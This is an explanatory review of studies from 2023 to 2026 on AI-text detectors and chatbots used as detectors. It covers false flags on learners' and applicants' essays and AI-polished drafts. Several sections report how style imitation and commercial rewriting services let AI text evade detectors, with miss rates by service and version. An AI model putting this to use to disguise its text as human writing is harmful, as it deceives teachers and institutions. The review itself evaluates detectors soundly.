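| Scientific imitations missed, out of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

All three products were close to perfect on plain AI text. They missed between 10% and 18% of the style imitations, and between 24% and 29% of the scientific ones. Pangram and GPTZero differed by two passages, which is far too few to rank them.

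The model produced less typical text from the start, and nobody reworded the imitations afterward. Even so, they remained quite different from human writing. GPTZero caught 76% of the scientific imitations and flagged none of the human scientific passages. The total variation distance between the two kinds of text is therefore roughly 0.76 or more, so a better detector could in principle have caught more of the imitations.

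Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the imitations they missed while flagging few human passages. A comparison under a policy cap on false positives would have shown how many more imitations they could catch.

It isn't clear why scientific writing was so much harder. Its conventions may leave less room for personal style, which would make a competent imitation closer to the real thing. Scientific writing was also the hardest material for Binoculars in GPTZero's own tests. But the results depended heavily on which language model wrote the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by one model, and only four and five by the other two. Groups of 33 are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

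The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* suggests that people probably use detectors most on scientific writing. If so, their weakness there matters more than the overall average implies. Patrick Traynor, an engineering professor, and colleagues examined detectors for use on scientific literature and judged them more harshly than Epoch AI or Jabarian and Imas did. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*, the team found the detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

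Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, which is 10% of the fiction passages. In the Chicago test, the product had flagged 0.3% of novel excerpts. The two tests used different thresholds and probably different versions, and the old novels may have been easier to recognize as human writing than recent short fiction. Epoch AI also took five passages from each author, so a few authors with an unusual style could account for most of the 16. Whatever the reason, a fiction magazine that relied on an advertised rate of 0.3% would have expected far too few false flags.

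### What "mixed" verdicts add

Epoch AI's counts of missed imitations include 12 that Pangram labeled "mixed" and six that GPTZero did. A teacher who looked into every mixed verdict would have missed only 18 imitations with Pangram and 26 with GPTZero.

Counting mixed verdicts as AI caught more AI text here without adding false positives, since no human passage got a mixed verdict, but a school could not rely on the same result. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both products rarely gave a plain "AI" verdict to essays from before ChatGPT, but their false positive rates rose sharply when mixed verdicts were counted too.

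Even for plain "AI" verdicts, 495 human-written passages are too few to show that either product would meet a 0.5% cap, especially because many of the passages share an author.

Much larger samples of human text support a very low false positive rate for Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected no AI text. Pangram flagged two of the pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593.

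### Asking a chatbot who wrote it

In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The author was later cleared.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, argue that Granta was only a few months early. They gave general-purpose language models one text at a time, with no web access or other tools, and asked each model to judge separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Each model also estimated how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI, and a text counted as AI-written if the estimate for its prose was at least half.

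Desai and colleagues tested ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, peer reviews and student essays. They reused the passages from the Chicago study and from Epoch AI, along with the 89 altered texts that Perkins and colleagues made in 2023. The table compares four of the models with Pangram 4.1.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | English human texts flagged |
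| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Of the 9,687 human texts in the right-hand column, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram flagged none, a difference too small to show which of the two wrongly flags fewer human texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, flagged more than 200, so not every chatbot a teacher might try has such a low error rate on human writing.

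Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents to reach the figure of 9,687. These included all non-English text, because the researchers suspected that some of it was produced with machine translation, and web pages with AI-written summaries attached. When those documents were added back, GPT-6.1 Sol misjudged about 1.0% of the human texts, Gemini 4 Carbon 0.3% and Pangram 0.1%. Some of these apparent errors may be correct detections of machine-made text, but the near-zero rates found without those documents apply only to fairly clean English prose.

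The overall detection rate is also a poor measure of how well the models detect imitations, because Epoch AI's imitations make up less than 2% of the fully AI texts. A model could miss every imitation and still catch 97% of those texts.

### How quickly the models improved

Until recently, chatbots were bad at detecting AI text. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. They averaged each model's accuracy over four kinds of text: human prose with human or AI ideas, and AI prose with human or AI ideas. On prose, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 55%, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94%.

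These averages are lower than the detection rates on fully AI-written text because they include human drafts that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes very lightly. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on those drafts because it is designed to ignore light AI editing.

More capable models were also better detectors, with a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and a standard index of general capability across 61 models. Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure also helps, because newer models train on a web with a lot of AI text. That would fit their other results, in which models were best at recognising writers, human or AI, whose work they had probably seen most often.

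Most of the collections were public, so the models may have seen the test documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories from after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 10 and 11, 2026, after the release of every model they tested on them. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of the articles that Pangram labeled AI and 1.8% of those Pangram labeled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78.2% and 0.5%, respectively.

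Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so the news test measures only agreement with Pangram. When a model and Pangram disagree, either could be right. The stories are better evidence that the models did not simply remember the answers.

The wording of the request made little difference to accuracy on prose. In a trial with about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 88.3% of the time with a bare question and 89.8% with the full instructions. Either way, it flagged more than 3% of the human documents as AI-written, far more than the 0.10% in the main test, perhaps because the trial included documents of a kind that the main count excluded. The 0.10% figure may not apply when a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot.

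### Explanations and cost

Unlike Pangram, a general-purpose model can explain its verdict and quote the passages it relied on. The models mostly cited the same evidence, though they agreed less on which piece was decisive. The features they mentioned, such as a tendency to hedge assertions, also match earlier research on AI writing.

Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes made a persuasive but unreliable argument that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than modern language models. When it used this argument on AI prose based on a person's ideas, it judged the prose correctly 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for such texts in general. The date may not have caused the mistakes, though. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same request twice.

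The specialised detector is no longer the cheapest option. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram 4.1. The Pangram figure assumes a price of 5 cents per 100 words. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas reported a fee of about 5 cents per 1,000 words, which would reduce the total to about $38. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the smaller sample, cost $195 per 1,000 documents.

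Bradley Emi of Pangram, who co-wrote the company's 2024 technical report, also co-wrote this study, and Pangram gave the researchers free credits. The company stands to gain from the good result for its own product, but not from the finding that a cheaper chatbot can match it. Another co-author works at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini 4 Carbon, and Google also supported the research. Desai and colleagues note that the testing company Vals AI had already found in September 2026, using private writing samples, that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

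### From 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors, which averaged 74% accuracy on plain ChatGPT text. Some products tested that autumn barely recognised text from other models. By June 2026, GPTZero missed only two of 297 plain passages from three companies' models. Detection probably improved mainly because vendors moved to trained classifiers, which they can retrain as new language models come out.

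Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that AI text would become harder to detect as models got better at imitating people. So far this has not happened with plain requests, even though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are far more capable than the models of 2023. But Epoch AI's imitations show that the same models can write less recognisably when asked to.

None of the three studies included Turnitin, the detector that many universities already have. The results for Pangram and GPTZero don't show how well Turnitin would perform, since products with similar results on plain AI text had different results once a rewriting service had reworded it.

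Most of the human texts came from practised writers (novelists, journalists, scientists and bloggers with a following). Desai and colleagues also included essays by students and English learners, but their headline false positive rate combines these essays with the other human texts. A near-zero rate on published prose may not hold for a first-year student writing to a template.

The tests were also almost entirely in English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of AI texts in other languages, though that was about twice as many as the open detector caught.

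Jabarian and Imas ran each text through one service once, and Epoch AI tried one kind of imitation, without paraphrasing or manual editing. Neither studied a person who keeps reworking a text to avoid detection or who combines several kinds of alteration. The miss rates of 10% to 18% on imitations therefore reflect a fairly modest effort, and a more persistent writer might well evade detection more often.

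The products also keep changing. Jabarian and Imas used the May 2025 version of Pangram, Epoch AI used version 3.3.2, and Desai and colleagues used version 4.1, so no two of the studies tested the same version. Because vendors can update a product without notice, Jabarian and Imas want independent testers to audit detectors regularly and publish the results, much as regulators do with bank stress tests.

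## How often detectors flag students' own writing

Experienced writers produced most of the human passages in the commercial tests. Students often write to a template, and some write in a second language, so a detector that never flags an experienced writer's work might still flag theirs. The best-known evidence is a small experiment from March 2023, and people still quote its main result as if it applied to the detectors sold today.

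### The 91 TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran two sets of human-written essays through seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and ZeroGPT. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers. These essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. The second set was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, about 13 years old, from the ASAP collection that Peng and colleagues later used.

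On average, the seven detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. The published version of the paper gives 61.3% for the TOEFL essays, as does Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, all seven detectors flagged 18, and at least one flagged 89.

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to vocabulary. Someone writing in a second language tends to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes the text more predictable and so lowers its perplexity. A learner might call a city "very big" where a more fluent writer would say "sprawling", and a language model assigns the first wording a higher probability. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

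To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. The average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. They also had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The first of these results is the better evidence. In the second, ChatGPT chose the simpler words, so the detectors may have been responding to real AI wording. That cannot explain the first result, where ChatGPT's changes made the essays look more human to the detectors. Pangram objects that the researchers counted the altered essays as human writing. This is a fair criticism of the 11.8% and the 56.7%, but the 61.2% comes from unaltered essays.

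Liang and colleagues also looked for the same pattern among professional researchers. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity. The evidence is fairly weak, because the p-value of 0.035 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Liang and colleagues did not run these abstracts through any detectors.

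### What the 61% can and cannot support

Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small, and all of the TOEFL essays came from one website. Adamson says in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* that these essays were all under 150 words, half the minimum Turnitin now requires.

The two groups of writers differed in more than their first language. One group was preparing for an English exam, while the other consisted of schoolchildren writing on different topics, so some of the gap could come from the task. The vocabulary check suggests that word choice explains much of the gap, but a fairer comparison would have had both kinds of writer answer the same question.

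The detectors have changed the most since the test. The researchers noted that most of the seven relied on GPT-2. Quill has since withdrawn its checker, and GPTZero says it stopped using perplexity later in 2023. Turnitin was not tested, but AcademicJobs' *Are AI Detectors Accurate in US Higher Education?* gives 61% as its false positive rate for non-native speakers. The article also says detectors flag 97% of TOEFL essays, but that figure is the share flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

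*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) quotes the result accurately but concludes from it that detectors misread international students more than any other group. Do argues that this happens because many detectors measure how predictable the writing is. Many did in 2023, but Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram now use trained classifiers. A classifier could still learn to associate plain wording with AI, so someone has to test the new products on learners' essays.

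A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports that across six experiments, detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native speakers and 3.2% of texts by native speakers. These figures are close to those of Liang and colleagues and far above any measured for the newest commercial detectors. They probably come mostly from detectors of the same generation as those Liang and colleagues tested, so they don't necessarily show that the problem is general.

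### The vendors' own tests

Turnitin responded in October 2023 with a test of its own product. For the test, Adamson took human-written texts from public collections and grouped them by length and by whether the writer's first language was English, with up to 2,000 texts in each group. Among texts of at least 300 words, the detector flagged 1.4% of those by second-language writers and 1.3% of those by first-language writers. Both rates are slightly, but not significantly, above the company's 1% target.

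The difference of 0.1 percentage points is not statistically significant. Even with 2,000 texts in each group, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be up to 0.8 points higher for second-language writers than for native speakers, but the test rules out a gap close to the 56 points found in the TOEFL experiment.

Turnitin did worse on texts of 150 to 300 words, where the gap between the groups was wider and the false positive rate was significantly above 1%. Adamson presents this as a reason for the 300-word minimum, which seems right. The result also partly supports Liang and colleagues, since it suggests that a commercial classifier also had trouble with short texts by language learners.

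Pangram and GPTZero have since published results on the same three collections, again using texts of at least 300 words. GPTZero compares all three products.

| Product and date of test | Second-language texts flagged | First-language texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnitin, October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, May 2026 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero 5.0, November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 | 0 of 4,097 |

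Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because Turnitin's figures are three years older than GPTZero's and Turnitin has changed its detector since. The companies also didn't test exactly the same texts, because GPTZero used a newer release of one collection and Turnitin tested only a sample.

GPTZero also reran the TOEFL experiment and flagged none of the 91 essays. That is a clear improvement on 2023, but the essays had been public for more than three years, so the detector may have been trained on them. GPTZero says it kept the test essays from another collection out of its training data, but does not say this about the TOEFL essays. Even if the detector was not trained on them, its true false positive rate on such writing could be about 3%, because 91 essays is a small sample.

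All three tests used only human writing, so they do not show how much AI text the detectors would have missed at the same settings. Independent researchers found that earlier versions of GPTZero and Pangram detected a high share of AI text and wrongly flagged little human writing, but they tested mostly professional prose. A convincing test on learners' writing would include AI essays on the same questions and report both false flags and missed AI text at the same threshold.

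### Independent tests on student work

Independent studies have mostly been too small to measure rates this low. In a study published in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* in February 2026, Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts: essays by learners of English, texts by professional writers, AI texts, and hybrids of human and AI writing. They classified each text as human, hybrid or AI based on the percentage of AI writing each detector reported.

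Turnitin classified 61% of the texts correctly and Originality.ai 69%. Most of the errors did not involve human writing, although other writers quote these figures as evidence that detectors are unfair to students. Turnitin correctly identified only 31% of the hybrid texts, and Originality.ai 2%.

If the four groups were equal in size, the published averages suggest that Turnitin misclassified between 6 and 10 of the 96 human texts, and Originality.ai between 2 and 6. Hadra and colleagues report that Originality.ai showed a borderline bias in favour of the professional writers (p = 0.058). That would fit with it misclassifying about four of the 48 learners' essays (8%) and none of the professional texts. With so few essays, the true rate for learners could be from about 2% to 20%.

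Turnitin's implied error rate of 6% to 10% is far above the company's 1% target. Part of the difference may come from how the texts were classified, since a human text labeled hybrid counts as an error. A low Turnitin score that a teacher would see only as an asterisk might have counted as one too. AcademicJobs gives accuracy as 58% on science and 96% on the humanities, but those figures combine human and AI texts, so they don't show whether science students face more false accusations.

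Two other tests of students' work found no false positives. Lucky Atamhenwan gave Turnitin 81 essays that ranged from entirely human to entirely AI-written, and it flagged none of the entirely human ones (Luckhurst, 2026, *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*). Only some of the 81 were entirely human, so the true false positive rate could still be several percent. Do cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that all received an AI score of zero. The true rate in that study could still be almost 2%, which is more than Turnitin's own estimate.

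*Who Writes What* (2025) compared groups of learners directly, using essays from ICNALE, a collection that all three vendors also used in their tests, and AI texts on the same subjects. The writers' level of English and language environment consistently affected the detectors' accuracy, while the effects of gender and academic field varied by detector. Accuracy reflects missed AI text as well as false flags, so these results don't show how many more learners the detectors would wrongly flag.

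### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, September 2026) reports a much larger independent test, using 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words, for a total of about 37,000 essays. Judging by the paper's standard errors, about 19,000 of these date from the three admissions cycles before applicants had ChatGPT.

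Isley and colleagues treated every flag on those older essays as a false positive. They ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 with stricter and looser definitions of a flag. GPTZero gives a confidence level with each verdict. In the table, an application counts as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of its essays.

| Verdicts counted as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applications, 2020 | Applications, 2021 | Applications, 2022 |
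| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

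GPTZero and Pangram each gave a plain "AI" verdict to well under 1% of individual essays. This supports what the vendors report, and the essays came from real applications instead of exam exercises. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, but its competitor Pangram had the lower rate of plain "AI" verdicts.

Counting "mixed" verdicts as false positives raised Pangram's false positive rate from about 0.1% of essays to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Neither product had given a "mixed" verdict to anything by the well-known authors in Epoch AI's test. A university that questioned applicants over any verdict other than "human" would have questioned roughly one in 16 of the 2020 applicants, whichever product it used.

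Both products flagged more essays in 2022 than in the two years before. The deadline that year was December 1, the day after ChatGPT came out. Isley and colleagues assume that none of the 2022 applicants used a language model, which is probably close to true. But other AI writing tools already existed, and a few applicants may have used them. If so, some of the 2022 flags were correct, and the rates for 2020 and 2021 are better estimates of how often the products flag students' own writing.

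Many of the submitted files contained headers or the essay question, and this stray text also affected the verdicts. When Isley and colleagues removed it before their main analysis, the verdict changed on 1,015 essays across all six years, including 865 that changed from "AI" to something else. It isn't clear how many of those essays were written by humans, but a teacher who uploads a file with the assignment question in it may get a different result from one who uploads only the student's words.

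The study found no evidence that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is the best independent evidence against a large gap today, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Only 1,580 applicants over the six years reported English test scores, so perhaps 800 applied before ChatGPT. At GPTZero's average rate of 0.8% of applications, about six of those 800 would have been falsely flagged, too few to reveal, say, twice the rate of other applicants.

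Data from after 2022 can't show how often detectors flag students' own writing, because some of the flagged essays may have been written with AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers found no such gap in essays from before ChatGPT, so most of the difference probably reflects how many applicants in each group used AI, rather than detector bias.

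### How small error rates add up

The rates for applications are several times those for essays because each applicant had five chances of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human essays, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false flag in n essays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a student writes 40 essays over a degree and never uses AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about a 33% chance of flagging at least one of them. The chance that it clears any one essay is 0.99, so the chance that it clears all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 0.67.

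| False positive rate per essay | Chance of a false flag in 5 essays | Chance of a false flag in 40 essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.9% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A small difference in the false positive rate matters more over a degree than on a single essay. At a rate of 1%, one honest student in three would be wrongly flagged at least once during a degree, compared with one in 26 at 0.1%.

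The calculation assumes that a detector's errors are random, but they may fall repeatedly on students with a particular style. If 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 40,000 essays, it flags 400. If the errors are random, about 330 students will have at least one essay flagged. At the same 1% false positive rate, the detector could instead flag every essay by ten students and none by the other 990.

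In the 2020 admissions data, false flags were spread widely, with only a slight tendency to fall on the same applicants. Pangram returned "AI" or "mixed" for 1.4% of essays. Random errors would have affected 6.8% of applications, and errors that always fell on the same people would have affected 1.4%. The actual figure was 6.3%. For GPTZero, counting the same verdicts, it was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% if errors were random. The data therefore show little sign of the small group Garland worried about, students whose style detectors would flag again and again. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme are a fairly uniform group, and the essays answered five different questions, so a whole year group at a school might show more of a pattern.

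Errors add up in the same way when a teacher uses several detectors and acts on a flag from any of them. In the 2023 experiment, the detectors' average false positive rate was 61%, but at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays.

### Second-language, neurodivergent and younger writers

There is now fairly good evidence that the leading detectors wrongly flag far fewer than 61% of second-language writers' essays of 300 words or more. GPTZero's November 2026 test covered 13,461 such essays from five collections without a false positive, as well as 914 essays by American school pupils who were still learning English. GPTZero ran the test itself, but the result agrees with the admissions study, which GPTZero did not run.

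The evidence is weaker for university coursework. Adamson noted in 2023 that there was no suitable public collection of full-length university essays by first- and second-language writers, and used mostly short, school-level tasks instead. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that academic writing in a second language has its own recurring features, which make it predictable. This could plausibly lead to false flags, but the paper is an exploratory case study and cannot show how common they are. Evidence is also limited for short answers by learners. Turnitin's own test found problems with these, and the later results from Pangram and GPTZero on the same collections left out texts under 300 words. GPTZero's rerun of the TOEFL essays did cover short texts, but only 91 of them.

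There is hardly any evidence on neurodivergent writers, such as autistic students or those with ADHD or dyslexia. The closest evidence covers 1,172 essays by American pupils with an individualised education programme or a Section 504 plan, the two main ways US schools arrange support for a disability. GPTZero flagged none of these essays, so it probably flags less than about 0.3% of essays by this group. But the group also includes pupils with physical disabilities, and GPTZero gives no separate figure for any one condition. A higher rate among autistic pupils could go unnoticed if they wrote only a few dozen of the essays. No comparable figure seems to exist for university students, or for Turnitin or Pangram.

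Detectors vary widely in how often they flag younger students' own writing. In the test by Peng and colleagues, research detectors flagged between 0.5% and 30.8% of American high school pupils' own essays. GPTZero 5.0 flagged none of 10,402 argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), including English learners and pupils with disabilities. GPTZero took these essays from the part of the PERSUADE 2.0 collection set aside for testing. If it trained on the rest, as this suggests, the test essays would have resembled its training data more closely than a typical school's essays do.

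No one appears to have published a false positive rate for primary school children's writing. Much of it is too short for Turnitin to score, but a teacher could still paste it into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it.

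## AI-edited drafts and rewriting services

The false positive rates above are for text written without a language model. A student can also write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it, which produces text that is not clearly human or AI-written. Another can have a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguise it with a rewriting service. Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested both kinds of text in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026. They concluded that students who honestly use AI to edit their work are now more likely to be punished than students who deliberately evade detection.

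### Abstracts before and after a rewriting service

Karr and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each. For the first, it polished the abstract on its own. For the second, it polished the abstract with the full article for context. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone.

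The researchers ran the originals and the AI versions through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. Then they put all the texts through one rewriting service and ran the detectors again. The table shows the share of texts flagged.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
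| Polished abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Abstract polished with the article for context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the rewriting service | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Neither product flagged any of the 306 older originals, so the false positive rate on such writing is probably no more than about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be correct, because nobody knows which of their writers used AI.

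The service had much the same effect whether a person or an AI had written the text. After it reworded the older human-written originals, Pangram flagged 0.3% of them and GPTZero 1.3%, even though a program had rewritten all of them.

The two detectors also agreed less about which texts were suspicious. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.50 to 0.20 on the older abstracts and from 0.54 to 0.22 on the recent ones. The detectors still gave the same result on about 95% of the recent texts, because both classified nearly all of them as human-written. But the published figures imply that each detector flagged about 45 of those 1,344 texts, and that only about 11 were flagged by both. A teacher who used one detector to confirm the other's flags would have dismissed most of them.

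### Differences between disciplines

Among the recent abstracts, flags were much more common in political science and theology than in chemistry.

| Discipline | Originals, Pangram | Originals, GPTZero | Polished, Pangram | Polished, GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
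| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. They found that texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, even after they accounted for length. But the analysis combined originals with AI versions, so it can't show that academic vocabulary raises the score of human writing.

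Neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts from political science and theology, which suggests that the normal writing style in these fields isn't enough to cause a flag. It seems more likely that recent authors in these fields used AI more often, though nobody has checked. Pangram appears more sensitive to polished text in theology (92%) than in chemistry (74%), but that difference is far too small to account for the twelvefold gap between the originals.

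### Is honest editing riskier than evasion?

The paper's conclusion compares polished abstracts, of which the detectors flagged 38% to 80%, with AI-written versions that had been through the rewriting service, of which they flagged 4% or less. This difference comes from the service rather than from honesty, since the service also reduced the flags on polished abstracts to between 3% and 4%. Without the service, abstracts written entirely by Gemini were the most likely to be flagged, with Pangram flagging 97% and GPTZero about 85%. An author who used AI only to polish an abstract was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who ran AI text through the service, but less likely than one who submitted AI text unchanged.

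Karr and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix. A flag on a polished abstract is a correct detection at a school that bans all AI writing, but it could lead to a false accusation at one that allows polishing. They write that comparing the two rates as ordinary errors would be "a category error", and that they are describing a difference in how policies affect people. The paper's opening summary leaves out this qualification. The study measured only flags, not how often schools punished anyone.

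Whether this editing is honest depends on how much AI help a school allows. Karr and colleagues say the polishing represents AI help that follows the guidelines, but they told Gemini to rewrite the abstracts and make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. Many of these edits would break the rules at a university that lets students use AI only to correct grammar.

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4, a later version, on student essays edited by a language model. It flagged 54.6% of the essays after minor corrections and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the content. This supports the concern about honest students better than the abstracts do. However, the researchers reduced Pangram's three labels to two, so some of the flagged essays may have received only the label "AI-assisted", which would have been accurate.

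The evidence that evasion is safe is weak partly because nobody checked whether the abstracts kept their meaning after the service rewrote them. Their average length grew from 180 words to 229, and their vocabulary became less varied, though some of that drop is expected when any text gets longer. A reader who knew the subject might have rejected some of them without a detector. The experiment also used published abstracts rather than student essays, and it tested only one service with one group of settings.

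### Newer detectors against rewriting services

The result may already be out of date. Pangram released version 3.2 on February 27, 2026, according to Thai's *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, and has since replaced it. The Decoder reported that the company says version 4 catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common rewriting services.

A vendor's reported accuracy on text from a rewriting service may not last. In August 2025, Pangram reported 90.3% accuracy on text from one such service. Karr and colleagues later used the same service, and Pangram's version 3.2 missed over 96% of the service's output. The service may have changed, or scientific abstracts may be harder to detect than the texts in Pangram's test.

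Rajendhran and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on three collections of AI text from rewriting services. The table shows how much of the text it identified as AI-written before and after the rewriting.

| Rewritten texts in the collection | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| 7,706 | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| 3,592 | 100% | 94.9% |

These results are below the company's figure of 98.83% but far above the 4% or less in the Notre Dame experiment. They are closer to those of the Becker Friedman Institute test, in which an earlier version of Pangram missed fewer than 1% of the texts from one service. The researchers are not entirely independent of Pangram, because one of them co-wrote its technical report on version 4 and the company gave the team research credits.

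Pangram 4 also performed well on older kinds of rewording. It detected 96.5% of the altered texts that Perkins and colleagues made in 2023, when most detectors missed most of them. It also detected all of the AI texts in a collection where a program had substituted synonyms. On another collection, its lowest detection rate was 80.2%, for one type of paraphrasing.

Version 4 also seems to flag more honest editing. In a test by Rajendhran and colleagues, it flagged 96.4% of the AI-reworded abstracts from the Notre Dame data, more than version 3.2 had, though the way they combined Pangram's labels may explain part of the increase. A detector that gets better at recognising disguised AI wording will probably also flag more drafts that students wrote themselves and polished with AI. That would narrow the gap Karr and colleagues described without making honest students any less likely to be flagged.

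A more recent comparison comes from a public leaderboard, which in October 2026 tested the output of 11 commercial services on seven commercial detectors. The service from the Notre Dame experiment did worst. On average, the detectors gave its texts a 13% probability of being human. Another service averaged 18%, and the other nine averaged between 60% and 96%.

These scores come from *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026). An average over seven products doesn't show how any one of them performed, and the texts were essays, emails and articles, not abstracts. Still, a service that evaded two leading detectors earlier in the year mostly failed by the autumn, while others still worked.

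### What rewriting services do to the facts

Wang and colleagues used the same leaderboard, for which each service had rewritten 33 AI-written texts, to test whether the services preserved facts. They wrote a program that listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and passages in quotation marks in each original, then checked whether these remained in the rewritten versions. Twenty of the originals contained at least one such detail.

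Each service changed or dropped at least one detail in 7 to 13 of those 20 texts. The services were worst at preserving quotations, and none kept more than four of the 15 word for word. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The rest were mostly sample phrases and rhetorical questions, which a program can reword without making the text false.

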